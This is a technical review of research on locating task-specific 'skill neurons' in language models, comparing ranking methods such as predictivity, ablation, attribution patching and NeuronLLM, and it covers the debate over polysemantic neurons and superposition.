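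Their evidence that the neurons don't respond to keywords is weaker. For the top SST-2 neuron, they listed the words whose vectors are most and least similar to its weights, and the words on which it is most and least active. They judged that none of these words convey sentiment. That's fair for "village" or "Nicol", but the low ends of the lists also include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "abusers". A neuron that partly responded to negative words would produce lists like these. Sentences that use the same words to express opposite opinions would be a better test.

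### Adding noise

The evidence so far concerns selectivity. To test whether the model depends on these neurons, Wang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 to the neurons' activations. They started with the most predictive neurons and worked down the ranking, measuring the model's accuracy as they went. On every task, accuracy fell much faster than when they disturbed neurons in random order.

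Wang and colleagues also used one task's neuron ranking to damage performance on another. On TweetEval, the rankings from SST-2 and IMDB did more harm than those from other types of task. For each pair of tasks, they measured the area between two accuracy curves, one for damaging neurons in the order of the source task's ranking and one for damaging them in random order. Pairs of the same type again stood out. However, they rescaled these areas separately for each damaged task. The results therefore show which rankings did the most harm, but not how much harm an unrelated ranking did, which a developer would need to know to judge collateral damage.

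The same neurons matter when the model learns the task in other ways. Adapter tuning inserts small trainable layers into the model, and BitFit trains only its bias terms. Neither changes a neuron's incoming or outgoing weights. In models trained either way, adding noise to the neurons found with soft prompts hurt performance more than adding noise to random neurons. This is stronger evidence than the random-prompt results that the neurons' importance comes from pretraining, because these models had no soft prompt that could have made them important.

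By contrast, Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had found that selective units in image classifiers were no more important than other units. But they measured selectivity with a different index. When Wang and colleagues ranked RoBERTa's neurons by that index, the top-ranked neurons were no more important than random ones. The two results therefore don't conflict, because whether selective neurons are important depends on how selectivity is measured.

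However, adding noise to a neuron's activation is a poor substitute for removing the neuron. Suppose the activation is 0.1 on negative sentences and 0.5 on positive ones. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 will push it across the midpoint, 0.3, only about 2% of the time, so the neuron keeps nearly all of its information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call adding noise a partial ablation, because the noisy activation still depends on the input.

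The noise also adds εvᵢ to the sublayer's output, where ε is the random number and vᵢ is the neuron's vector of outgoing weights. With noise in thousands of neurons, these changes add up. The loss of accuracy may then reflect how much they disrupt later layers rather than how much the model relied on the neurons' information. The random neurons control for the number of neurons that receive noise, but not for the length of their outgoing vectors. If skill neurons have longer ones, the same noise will do more damage.

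Li and Janson distinguish the two effects as deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false information. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, they replaced each component's output with the best possible constant, which deletes all the information it carried about the input. For the median component, this raised the loss by only 11% as much as zero ablation did, and the other 89% was spoofing. The result shows how misleading the size of a drop can be, though the proportion may differ for single neurons, since they tested attention heads and whole feed-forward sublayers.

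Wang and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that RoBERTa is unusually sensitive to these neurons, but it doesn't show what the model could still do without them. Their published code, THU-KEG's *Skill-Neuron*, can also replace activations with zeros or averages, though they recommend noise. More recent work tends to remove the neurons outright. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, Li and Subramani (2026) set groups of neurons to zero and compare the damage with that from zeroing random groups of the same size, using examples they kept out of the search.

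### Keeping only 2% of neurons active

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues left the skill neurons intact and disabled nearly all the others. In the top nine of RoBERTa's 12 layers, they kept the 2% of neurons with the highest predictivity for the task and fixed the other 98% at their baseline activations. A neuron with a fixed activation adds the same vector every time, so they could delete it and add that vector to the layer's constant terms. This reduced the model to 66.6% of its original parameters and made it about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast.

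They then tuned prompts for the smaller models. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.3% on SST-2, from 91.6% to 87.6% on IMDB, and from 85.7% to 81.0% on QNLI. The largest drop was on MNLI, from 76.8% to 70.0%. On the two topic tasks, accuracy changed by a point or less.

The most interesting result is for TweetEval, where the pruned model scored 69.0%, only a point below the full one, while the best pair of neurons scored 56.0%. The pruned model kept 2% of the neurons in nine layers, or roughly 550, which were apparently enough to make up for what the pair lacked. The skill of judging tweets therefore seems to be spread over more neurons than that of judging film reviews, but still over a small part of the upper layers.

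This is fairly strong evidence that a small set of neurons in those layers is nearly enough for each task, because pruning tests what the chosen neurons can do while most others stay fixed. Adding noise can't show this, since it tests what happens when the chosen neurons malfunction.

But the 2% figure understates how much of the model was still in use. The bottom three layers kept all 9,216 of their neurons, all 12 layers kept their attention sublayers, and the frozen neurons still contributed their average activations. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that fixing a component at its average removes only the information that varies between inputs and keeps whatever is constant. A neuron that is equally active on every film review, perhaps because it responds to film reviews in general, would therefore have the same effect when frozen. The 2% are nearly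 enough to tell positive reviews from negative ones once the rest of the model is set up for reviews.

Wang and colleagues didn't report what happens when a random 2% of neurons stay active instead. The prompt could adapt to whichever neurons remained, and the lower layers might compute much of what easy tasks need, so random neurons might also do quite well. Without that comparison, it's hard to know how much of the result is due to the choice of neurons.

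### A second model and harder sentences

These experiments used only one model, English text and classification tasks, which Wang and colleagues list as limitations. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later extended the search to a model that generates text, but reported only correlations.

Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, repeated the search in RoBERTa-base and T5-base. T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. They examined only the encoder because the method requires activations on prompt tokens, and the decoder has no prompt tokens. Besides sentiment and QNLI, their tasks included recognizing paraphrases and making ethical judgements. For each dataset, they used five prompts of 100 tokens, one that other researchers had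 published and four that they trained themselves.

Both models had a few highly predictive neurons for each dataset, mostly in the upper layers. In RoBERTa, the best of these neurons again roughly matched the accuracy of the whole model, while in T5 they were sometimes less accurate. The rankings were again more similar between tasks of the same type than between tasks of different types.

Ackermann and Ohmer also replaced noise with zero ablation, because activations are much larger in T5 than in RoBERTa and the same amount of noise would not have tested both models fairly. They set between 1% and 15% of the neurons to zero. In both models, zeroing the most predictive neurons did much more damage than zeroing random ones. This partly addresses a gap in the noise experiments, because zeroing a neuron removes its information, although it can still cause spoofing.

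The comparison with random neurons is less informative for T5, where ablating random neurons did almost nothing. T5's activations are sparse, so most randomly chosen neurons would already have been at zero, and removing them would change nothing. A better control would be random neurons that are about as active as the skill neurons.

Ackermann and Ohmer mainly wanted to see what happens on adversarial examples, which are sentences altered slightly to fool a model while keeping their meaning, through changes such as typos, synonyms and distracting additions. They took their examples from AdversarialGLUE and used the same prompts as for the ordinary data. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 45.3% on SST-2, from 90.4% to 45.1% on QNLI, and from 87.1% to 37.2% on QQP, a set of paired questions that may or may not be paraphrases. T5 did just as badly on SST-2 but scored 60.1% on QNLI and 59.2%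 on QQP.

Ackermann and Ohmer then ranked the neurons again on the adversarial sentences. The new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.57 to 0.84 in T5, but only −0.01 to 0.07 in RoBERTa. Zeroing the neurons found on ordinary sentences also reduced T5's accuracy on adversarial QNLI and QQP more than zeroing random neurons did, which was not true of RoBERTa. They suggest that a model may be more robust if it keeps using the same skill neurons on adversarial input.

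The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. T5's advantage on QQP may not be real, since 59% of the adversarial pairs share one label and always predicting that label would score 59%. T5's neuron rankings also tend to correlate more in general, probably because neurons that are always inactive rank near the bottom every time. Ackermann and Ohmer adjusted for this and still found a clear difference between the models. RoBERTa was already below 50% on all three adversarial sets, so ablation had little useful performance to remove.

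The two models did not face equally hard tests either. The adversarial examples came from attacks on models based on BERT and RoBERTa, so T5 may have done better because nobody had designed them to fool it. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to attack each model with examples made for it and check whether T5's skill neurons keep their places in the ranking.

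## Ranking neurons in models that generate text

Predictivity compares a neuron's activation with a label, so it needs a task with a few fixed answers. Most current models generate free text, and a summary or translation has no single correct label. Some researchers therefore replace the label with a number that every example has, and look for neurons whose activations rise and fall with it. Others estimate how much each neuron's activation changes the model's output, regardless of what the activation predicts.

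### Soft prompts without labels

Zhao, Wang and colleagues used the first approach with Qwen 1.5, a 1.8-billion-parameter model that generates text one token at a time. Each token in such a model can use information only from the tokens before it, so they put the soft prompt after the instruction, whereas the experiments on RoBERTa had put it before the sentence. They trained 20 prompt vectors and recorded every neuron's activation on them.

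They then chose an auxiliary measure, which can be any number computed for each example, such as the model's loss. If aⱼ is a neuron's activation on one prompt token for example j, and mⱼ is the measure, the neuron's score on that token is the Pearson correlation

r = Σⱼ (aⱼ − ā)(mⱼ − m̄) / √( Σⱼ (aⱼ − ā)² · Σⱼ (mⱼ − m̄)² )

where ā and m̄ are averages over the examples. The method keeps each neuron's highest correlation across the 20 tokens and ranks the neurons by its absolute value. If the measure is 1 for one label and 0 for the other, this finds neurons that predict the label, much as predictivity does.

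In one test, GPT-4 was told to write a question and answer using either spatial reasoning or metaphor, and the measure recorded which skill it had been told to use. The top neuron's activations differed clearly between the two. But this measure describes the kind of text, not how well the skill was used. In the paper's example, a ball is to the right of a box, the box is on a table, and the answer places the ball to the right of the table, which doesn't follow. A neuron that responded to words like "box" and "table" would also have scored well.

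The arithmetic test needed no labels because it used the model's loss on each of a set of multiple-choice questions from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests. Zhao, Wang and colleagues took a neuron strongly correlated with the loss and read the ten questions on which its activation was lowest. All ten were multiplications that can be solved from the last digit alone, such as 56510 × 52373. The product must end in 0 because 0 × 3 = 0, which identifies 2959598230 as the answer without long multiplication. Across the whole dataset, the neuron's activations clearly differed between questions with this shortcut and those without it.

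The method found this shortcut without being designed to look for shortcuts, which is a nice result, but it doesn't show that the model uses the shortcut. If such questions are easier for any reason, the model's loss on them will be lower, and a neuron that only tracks the model's confidence would separate the two groups just as well. A direct test would be to change the wrong options so that they all end in the correct digit.

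### From gradients to rankings

The second route uses the gradient of an output with respect to a neuron's activation, which is the rate at which the output changes as the activation rises. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to adjust weights in training, can compute this for every neuron in a single backward pass. An attribution score is a number that estimates how much a neuron's activation changes the answer.

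Song, He and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find neurons for whole tasks in *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?* They gave Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat five solved examples of a task followed by a new one. Noise did the most harm when added to the special tokens that mark where the user's and the model's turns begin and end. So they computed the loss on those tokens only, took its gradient with respect to each neuron's gate weights, and selected the 5% of neurons with the largest values (17,613 of 352,256).

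They repeated this for eight tasks and then multiplied the selected neurons' activations by 0 or 0.05, using whichever worked better for each task. The table gives average accuracy.

| Neurons inhibited | Task they were selected for | The other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Random 5% | 55.3% | 54.2% |
| 5% with the largest gradients over all tokens | 36.1% | 39.8% |
| 5% with the largest gradients at special tokens | 13.8% | 26.8% |

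The neurons clearly matter, but they are not very specific to the target task. Other tasks lost 30 points on average, compared with 43 for the target task. With the neurons selected for judging cause and effect, that task kept 66% of its original accuracy, while news topic classification kept only 20%.

The drops are also suspiciously large. Accuracy on sentiment fell from 68.8% to 3.3%, although the task has only two answers. A model that could no longer judge sentiment but still answered "positive" or "negative" would be right about half the time. The outputs that Song and colleagues print are fluent but irrelevant; one begins with news about pop stars. The model seems to have stopped answering the question, which isn't so surprising because the method selects neurons by their effect on the tokens that organize the conversation.

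### The neuron empirical gradient

A gradient describes only very small changes, so it might not predict much about the effect of moving an activation a long way. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) asked seven models for facts, such as the capital of Japan, shifted the activation of one neuron at a time by up to 10 in either direction, and measured the probability of the correct answer. For shifts of up to 2, the probability changed almost linearly with the shift (a correlation of at least 0.95) for 92% to 97% of the sampled neurons in six of the models, and for 65% in Qwen2.5-7B.

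The slope of that line is the neuron empirical gradient. Measuring it takes about 100 runs of the model for each neuron and prompt, so they proposed an estimate:

empirical gradient ≈ computed gradient × sign of the activation

In Llama-2-7B, this estimate correlated at 0.81 with the measured slopes, compared with 0.30 for the computed gradient alone. The correction is odd, because for small shifts the computed gradient should already have the same sign as the slope. It would make sense if a positive shift in the experiment moved the activation away from zero rather than upwards, but the paper presents it only as an empirical finding.

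To find neurons for a skill, they computed this estimate for every answer choice in a multiple-choice question. A neuron ranks high if its gradient is consistently the largest, or consistently the smallest, for the correct answer. They then answered new questions by a vote among the top neurons. The table compares this vote in Llama-2-7B with a similar one based on activations and with the model's own answers.

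| Task | Model's own answer | Vote by activations | Vote by gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topics of news articles | 58.8% | 84.9% | 70.2% |
| Recognizing paraphrases | 52.4% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Commonsense questions | 61.0% | 61.3% | 63.9% |
| Facts in several languages | 60.8% | 62.2% | 63.7% |

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga conclude that gradients do better than activations on tasks that require knowledge. But in Llama-2-7B the advantage is only 1.5 to 2.6 points on about a thousand test questions, and in Qwen2.5-7B activations did slightly better on both tasks. The paraphrase result is more informative, because the model itself was barely better than chance, yet its neurons contained enough information to get more than 80% right.

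The ranking also separates neurons poorly. Even the lowest-ranked blocks of 64 neurons predicted answers by voting more accurately than random guessing. Part of the reason may be that the gradient of an answer's probability is proportional to that probability. A higher probability for an answer therefore scales up the gradients of all neurons for that answer, including neurons that contribute nothing specific to the task.

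The rankings also depend on the particular answer words. In the paraphrase task, the selected neurons remained just as useful with new instructions and new solved examples, but were much less useful with new answer words. In RoBERTa, by contrast, rankings by predictivity barely changed with the answer words. The method also handles only single-token answers.

### Attribution patching

A neuron can have a large activation or a large gradient without being important for a task. In their study of 46 tasks, Han and colleagues use attribution patching, which combines the gradient with a comparison between two inputs.

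Take the sentence "The keys on the table", which should continue with "are", and an altered version, "The key on the table", which should continue with "is". Let M be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", before it converts the scores into probabilities. Each neuron then gets the attribution score

sᵢ = (aᵢ(original) − aᵢ(altered)) × ∂M/∂aᵢ

with the gradient taken on the original sentence. Here are four neurons with invented numbers, all at the word "table":

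| Neuron | Activation with "keys" | Activation with "key" | Gradient | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| C | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| D | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.40 |

If M is 3.0 on the original sentence, replacing neuron A's activation with its value from the altered sentence should lower M to about 2.4. Neuron B is the most active of the four, but its activation hardly differs between singular and plural. Neuron C's activation separates the two very well, so it would have high predictivity, but a small change in that activation has no effect on the choice between "are" and "is". Neuron D makes the model favor "is", so replacing its activation should raise M to about 3.4. To rank neurons for a task, the researcher averages the scores over many such sentence pairs.

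Counterfactual ablation, also called activation patching, computes these numbers exactly, but Li and Subramani point out that it takes a separate run for every component. For Llama-2-7B, that would mean 352,256 runs for one pair of sentences. Attribution patching needs one run for each sentence plus a single backward pass.

But the score assumes that M changes linearly between the two activations. Suppose neuron A's effect on M levels off once its activation passes 1. At 2.0 the gradient is zero and so is the score, yet lowering the activation to 0.5 would still reduce M. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, and *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes how this improves on a single local gradient. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead adds a second-order term, which accounts for how the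 gradient changes between the two inputs. The basic version of this correction takes two backward passes instead of one.

The straight-line assumption matters more in some models than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in models that control robots. In one of them, GR00T N1.7, the effects from the two methods had a correlation of 0.95. In another, π0.5, attribution patching predicted that changing the direction in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of all the changes tested, but activation patching showed a negative effect. Anyone who uses attribution patching on a new model should therefore check at least the top of the ranking with activation patching.

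Attribution patching also needs pairs of inputs that differ in one relevant respect and have different correct next words. Such pairs are easy to write for grammar or addition but much harder to write for summarizing a report. The gradient methods described so far apply to models that generate text, but mostly score neurons by their effect on the choice of a single token.

### Neurons that help and neurons that hurt

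A list of the neurons that most support the correct answer would leave out neuron D. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue that such neurons should be listed separately. Their method, NeuronLLM, turns every task into four-option multiple-choice questions and presents each question three times, with the options in a different order each time. A neuron that simply favours the letter B helps when B is correct and hurts when it isn't, so its effects tend to cancel out.

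Let P(x) be the probability of the correct option when the neuron's activation is x, and let a be its actual activation. The score for one question is

s = (a/16) × Σₖ P′(ka/16), for k = 1 to 16

where P′ is the gradient. This is another use of integrated gradients, and the sum approximates P(a) − P(0), the probability that the correct option would lose under zero ablation. Neurons with consistently positive scores help the task, and neurons with consistently negative ones hurt it. NeuronLLM discards neurons that help on one example and hurt on another, adds up the scores of the rest, and returns the top 100 and the bottom 100. It does all this from only five examples per task.

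P is the probability relative to the other three options, not to the whole vocabulary. This matters because an earlier method that used the whole vocabulary selected neurons that mostly made the model more likely to answer with some letter. When Li, Pang and colleagues doubled the activations of those neurons, the probability of the correct option rose by 139% on average, but that of the wrong options also rose, by 106%. With the helpful and harmful neurons from NeuronLLM, the probability of the correct option rose by 184% and that of the wrong ones fell by 21%.

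To test the rankings on four tasks, they silenced neurons by setting their activations to zero and excited neurons by doubling their activations. To worsen performance, they silenced helpful neurons, excited harmful ones, or did both. To improve it, they did the reverse. The changes below are relative to the model's original accuracy and averaged over the tasks, with 100 neurons modified in every case.

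| Model | Aim | Helpful only | Harmful only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | Worsen | −42.1% | −44.6% | −51.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | Improve | +14.3% | +10.8% | +16.7% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | Worsen | −46.0% | −28.9% | −54.2% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | Improve | +19.3% | +19.3% | +22.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | Worsen | −22.8% | −26.0% | −33.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | Improve | +7.9% | +3.7% | +9.2% |

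The best evidence that harmful neurons exist is that silencing them improved accuracy in all three models. Exciting them also made the models worse, but spoofing may account for some of that damage. The advantage of changing both helpful and harmful neurons means less than it seems to, because Li, Pang and colleagues tried every mixture from all helpful to all harmful in steps of 10% and reported the best. The combined result was therefore likely to match or beat the results of changing either kind alone.

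A drop of 51% leaves Llama-2-7B at about 26% accuracy, roughly what guessing among four options would give. The model may have lost the skill, or it may no longer be able to match its answer to the right letter. Evidence from Baichuan suggests that the second explanation is partly right. Changing 100 neurons that appeared on the lists of several tasks worsened performance on the four tasks by 53.0% on average, almost as much as changing the neurons selected for each task.

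After Li, Pang and colleagues removed the shared neurons, the remaining ones mainly affected their own task. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) reports the same for newer models. In GPT-OSS-20B and two Gemma models, suppressing the top 0.5% of neurons by attribution score, excluding those common to all seven tasks, reduced accuracy only on the task used to rank them. Before shared neurons are removed, any attribution ranking for a single task probably includes both shared and task-specific neurons.

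Whether a neuron helps or hurts also depends on the task. In Llama-2-7B, exciting the neurons that help with sentiment and silencing those that hurt it improved sentiment accuracy by 10.7% but worsened performance on commonsense reasoning by 11.8%. Doing the same with the neurons for commonsense reasoning improved performance on that task by 10.7% and worsened it on sentiment by 18.3%.

### Do the methods find the same neurons?

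The soft-prompt method ranks neurons by what their activations predict, while attribution patching and NeuronLLM rank them by their estimated effect on the answer. The vote by gradients combines the two approaches by measuring neurons' effects and then ranking neurons by how well those effects predict the correct answer. These methods may select different neurons, since a neuron can predict the answer without influencing it. For the same reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends that classifiers trained on a model's activations be used only to generate hypotheses. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the features that produced a classifier's score were largely different from those that drove the model's text, although these features were learned combinations of activations and not single neurons.

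No study seems to have run the four methods in this section on the same model and counted the neurons they share, and the closest comparisons cover other methods. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared six rankings in BERT-era models and found that the best ones shared more than 60% of their top neurons. All six were predictive, so the study doesn't show how they would compare with a causal ranking.

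In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) included both kinds, but they ranked rows of weight matrices, some of them in attention sublayers, instead of whole neurons. They measured agreement by the Jaccard index, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. Two random lists that each contain 30% of the rows would score about 0.18. Three attribution methods (integrated gradients, a second method, and a combination of the two) averaged 0.63 to 0.68. The combination must have raised the agreement, since it is built from the other two. Three simpler scores, based on weights and activations, averaged only 0.44 in the feed-forward sublayers of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.37 in those of Qwen3-8B.

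They also tested how well each ranking identified rows the model can do without. Ranking rows by average activation gave almost the same order from 8 texts as from 128, with a rank correlation of 0.994. Yet deleting the 30% of rows it placed lowest in Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity to about 140,000, compared with 98 when rows were ranked by integrated gradients. A ranking can therefore be very reproducible and still be wrong about which rows matter. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, among eight scores for selecting neurons, every score that used gradients did better than all three that used only activations, and the best one combined gradients and activations.

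Disagreement between two causal rankings is harder to interpret. When Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose deletion would make a model refuse harmful requests, the two attribution methods identified largely different rows, yet deleting either set produced refusals. If several sets of neurons can have the same effect, two rankings may share few neurons without either being wrong. A useful comparison of the four methods would therefore have to measure overlap and also ablate each method's top neurons in the same model, on examples not used to produce any of the rankings.

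## Whether a single neuron has a single job

Deleting a neuron removes everything it does, regardless of the method used to rank it. If the same neuron helps a model judge sentiment and add numbers, deleting it damages both skills. The developer could choose other neurons instead, but this doesn't help if most of them have equally mixed roles. Many interpretability researchers in the early 2020s believed that most neurons did, but in the autumn of 2026 researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that most don't.

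### The case for mixed neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemanticity seemed to be worse in language models. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, these explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

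Superposition would explain such results. A list of n numbers can hold only n exactly perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. In 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 1/√4,096, or 1.6%. If a network gives each concept its own random direction, reading off one concept picks up about 1.6% of any other concept that is present. Random errors grow with the square root of their number, so 100 other concepts would produce an error of about 16%. The scheme works as long as few concepts occur together. But each direction involves nearly all of the n numbers, so if those numbers are activations, nearly every neuron takes part in nearly every concept.

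*Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) showed that small networks learn to store more concepts than they have neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an introduction for general readers, describes a version with 400 features and 30 neurons. When each feature was rare enough, the network stored more than 30 of them, with some confusion between them. However, those 30 units had no activation function, which makes them more like entries of the residual stream than like the neurons of a feed-forward sublayer.

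Anthropic also tried to discourage superposition with a new activation function, SoLU. *Anthropic's SoLU* reports that this made models perform worse until the researchers added an extra normalization step, which may have allowed superposition to return through small activations. This is weak evidence that models benefit from superposition.

If a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition, some neurons must serve more than one concept. But these polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can also occur when there are enough neurons for every concept. For example, two neurons can store two concepts with activations (1, 1) for the first and (1, −1) for the second. Both neurons then respond to both concepts.

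Many researchers nevertheless stopped studying neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call these directions features and hope each stands for one concept. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1. They split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features and revealed curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons.

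Other researchers had warned against trusting descriptions of single neurons. Antverg and Belinkov argued in 2022 that a model does not necessarily use the information a neuron encodes. A 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the explanation given for a neuron can change with the dataset, according to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026).

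### Circuits made of neurons

If models spread each concept over many neurons, explaining a behaviour should take far more neurons than learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by looking for circuits, small sets of units that can produce a behaviour nearly on their own.

Their main task was subject-verb agreement, in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like" and not "likes". They ranked units by attribution score on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top k, and replaced all the others with their averages. Let m be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over 40 new pairs. Then

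faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

A second measure, completeness, is the same fraction computed with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4.0 in the full model and 0 with every unit ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 and the model without it gives 0.2, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

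About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect values of both, which is as small as the circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier work missed this. Earlier comparisons used the entries of the sublayer's output vector instead of the activations, and circuits made of those entries were about 100 times larger. Earlier work also relied on integrated gradients, while Arora and colleagues got smaller circuits with RelP, which takes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model whose nonlinear parts are frozen at their values for the current input.

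The 200 counts the same neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. On the other hand, 200 is a lot of neurons for choosing between two forms of a verb, and the attention sublayers kept working throughout. The result is good evidence against the idea that models spread grammatical number over many thousands of neurons. It doesn't show that these neurons have no other job, because only agreement was measured, and the same ablation might also have damaged the model's arithmetic.

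Arora and colleagues also examined how the chat version of the model answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question they found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, which they labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by numbers between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", at least one of these multipliers changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

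Arora and colleagues could change the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions by scaling the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group between zero and twice its normal value. So some neurons have an identifiable job that affects the output. But the 23 neurons are weak evidence of how common such neurons are, because Arora and colleagues chose them for their clear descriptions, and the other 234 may be harder to interpret.

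### One main job for each sign

In October 2026 Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped find the cat-and-car neuron, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata now thinks the field misread that neuron. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, the new reading is that the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share.

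Cammarata's estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Each neuron has two poles, its positive and negative activations, and the audits count them separately. By this count, about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many also do smaller, related things. About 7% do two related things, and researchers can't yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%.

These numbers depend on what the auditor counts as one job and how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against relying on the exact figure.

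Whether we count neurons or poles matters for anyone who wants to delete neurons. Suppose a neuron's positive activations concern cooking and its negative ones concern contract law. Each pole has one job, so both would be in the 90%. Setting the neuron's activation to zero would still remove both jobs. A developer could remove only the cooking job by zeroing only the positive activations, but the methods described so far delete whole neurons.

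Cammarata has a different explanation for neurons that seem mixed, called recursive generalization. During training, a neuron takes on new jobs, each related to the last. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the combination arbitrary.

The two explanations make different predictions about small networks. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should use the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 that varied 300-fold in size and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. Later architectural improvements, with no change in size or training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer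 from almost none in the original network to 99–100%.

This is evidence against superposition in InceptionV1. It applies less well to language models, because the last layer of an image classifier feeds directly into a list of named categories, which makes neurons there unusually likely to match concepts that people have words for.

### Testing the descriptions

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Tigges and colleagues published technical tests of it in November, in the same paper that measured how few activations matter per token. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, rather than comparing the texts that activate it. They then grouped the neuron's activations into modes, each with its own pattern of causes and effects. Most of the neurons they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all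 of the neuron's influence.

"Nearly all" leaves room for a second job. One of the neurons, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Deleting the neuron would barely change the model's average loss on tornadoes, but it could matter in the few passages where that mode is active. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are polysemantic.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested it in three ways.

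- A second model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, in passages where it is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues ablated the neuron and put the predicted activations in its place. This recovered 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired.
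- The model wrote new text intended to activate the neuron. Some of this text activated it more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second test, replacing activations, is the most demanding of the three because the description must be right about when the neuron is active and how strongly. A description that got only the topic right would do well at ruling out random text, and writing text that strongly activates a neuron requires knowing only one of its jobs. But the second test was on strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues found that neurons matter most and descriptions are most accurate, so a neuron's weaker activations have little effect on the result.

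Several researchers had responded to Cammarata's essay before this paper appeared. In the MIT Technology Review account, Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Cammarata agreed that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Hilton could be right even if every neuron has one job, because knowing what each neuron does is not enough to understand how hundreds of thousands of them work together.

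### Which texts the model was reading

A more specific objection concerns the data Goodfire used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that a theory of a neuron is valuable for what it predicts in new situations, so the choice of documents matters. The post suggests testing kinds of text including random words, invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

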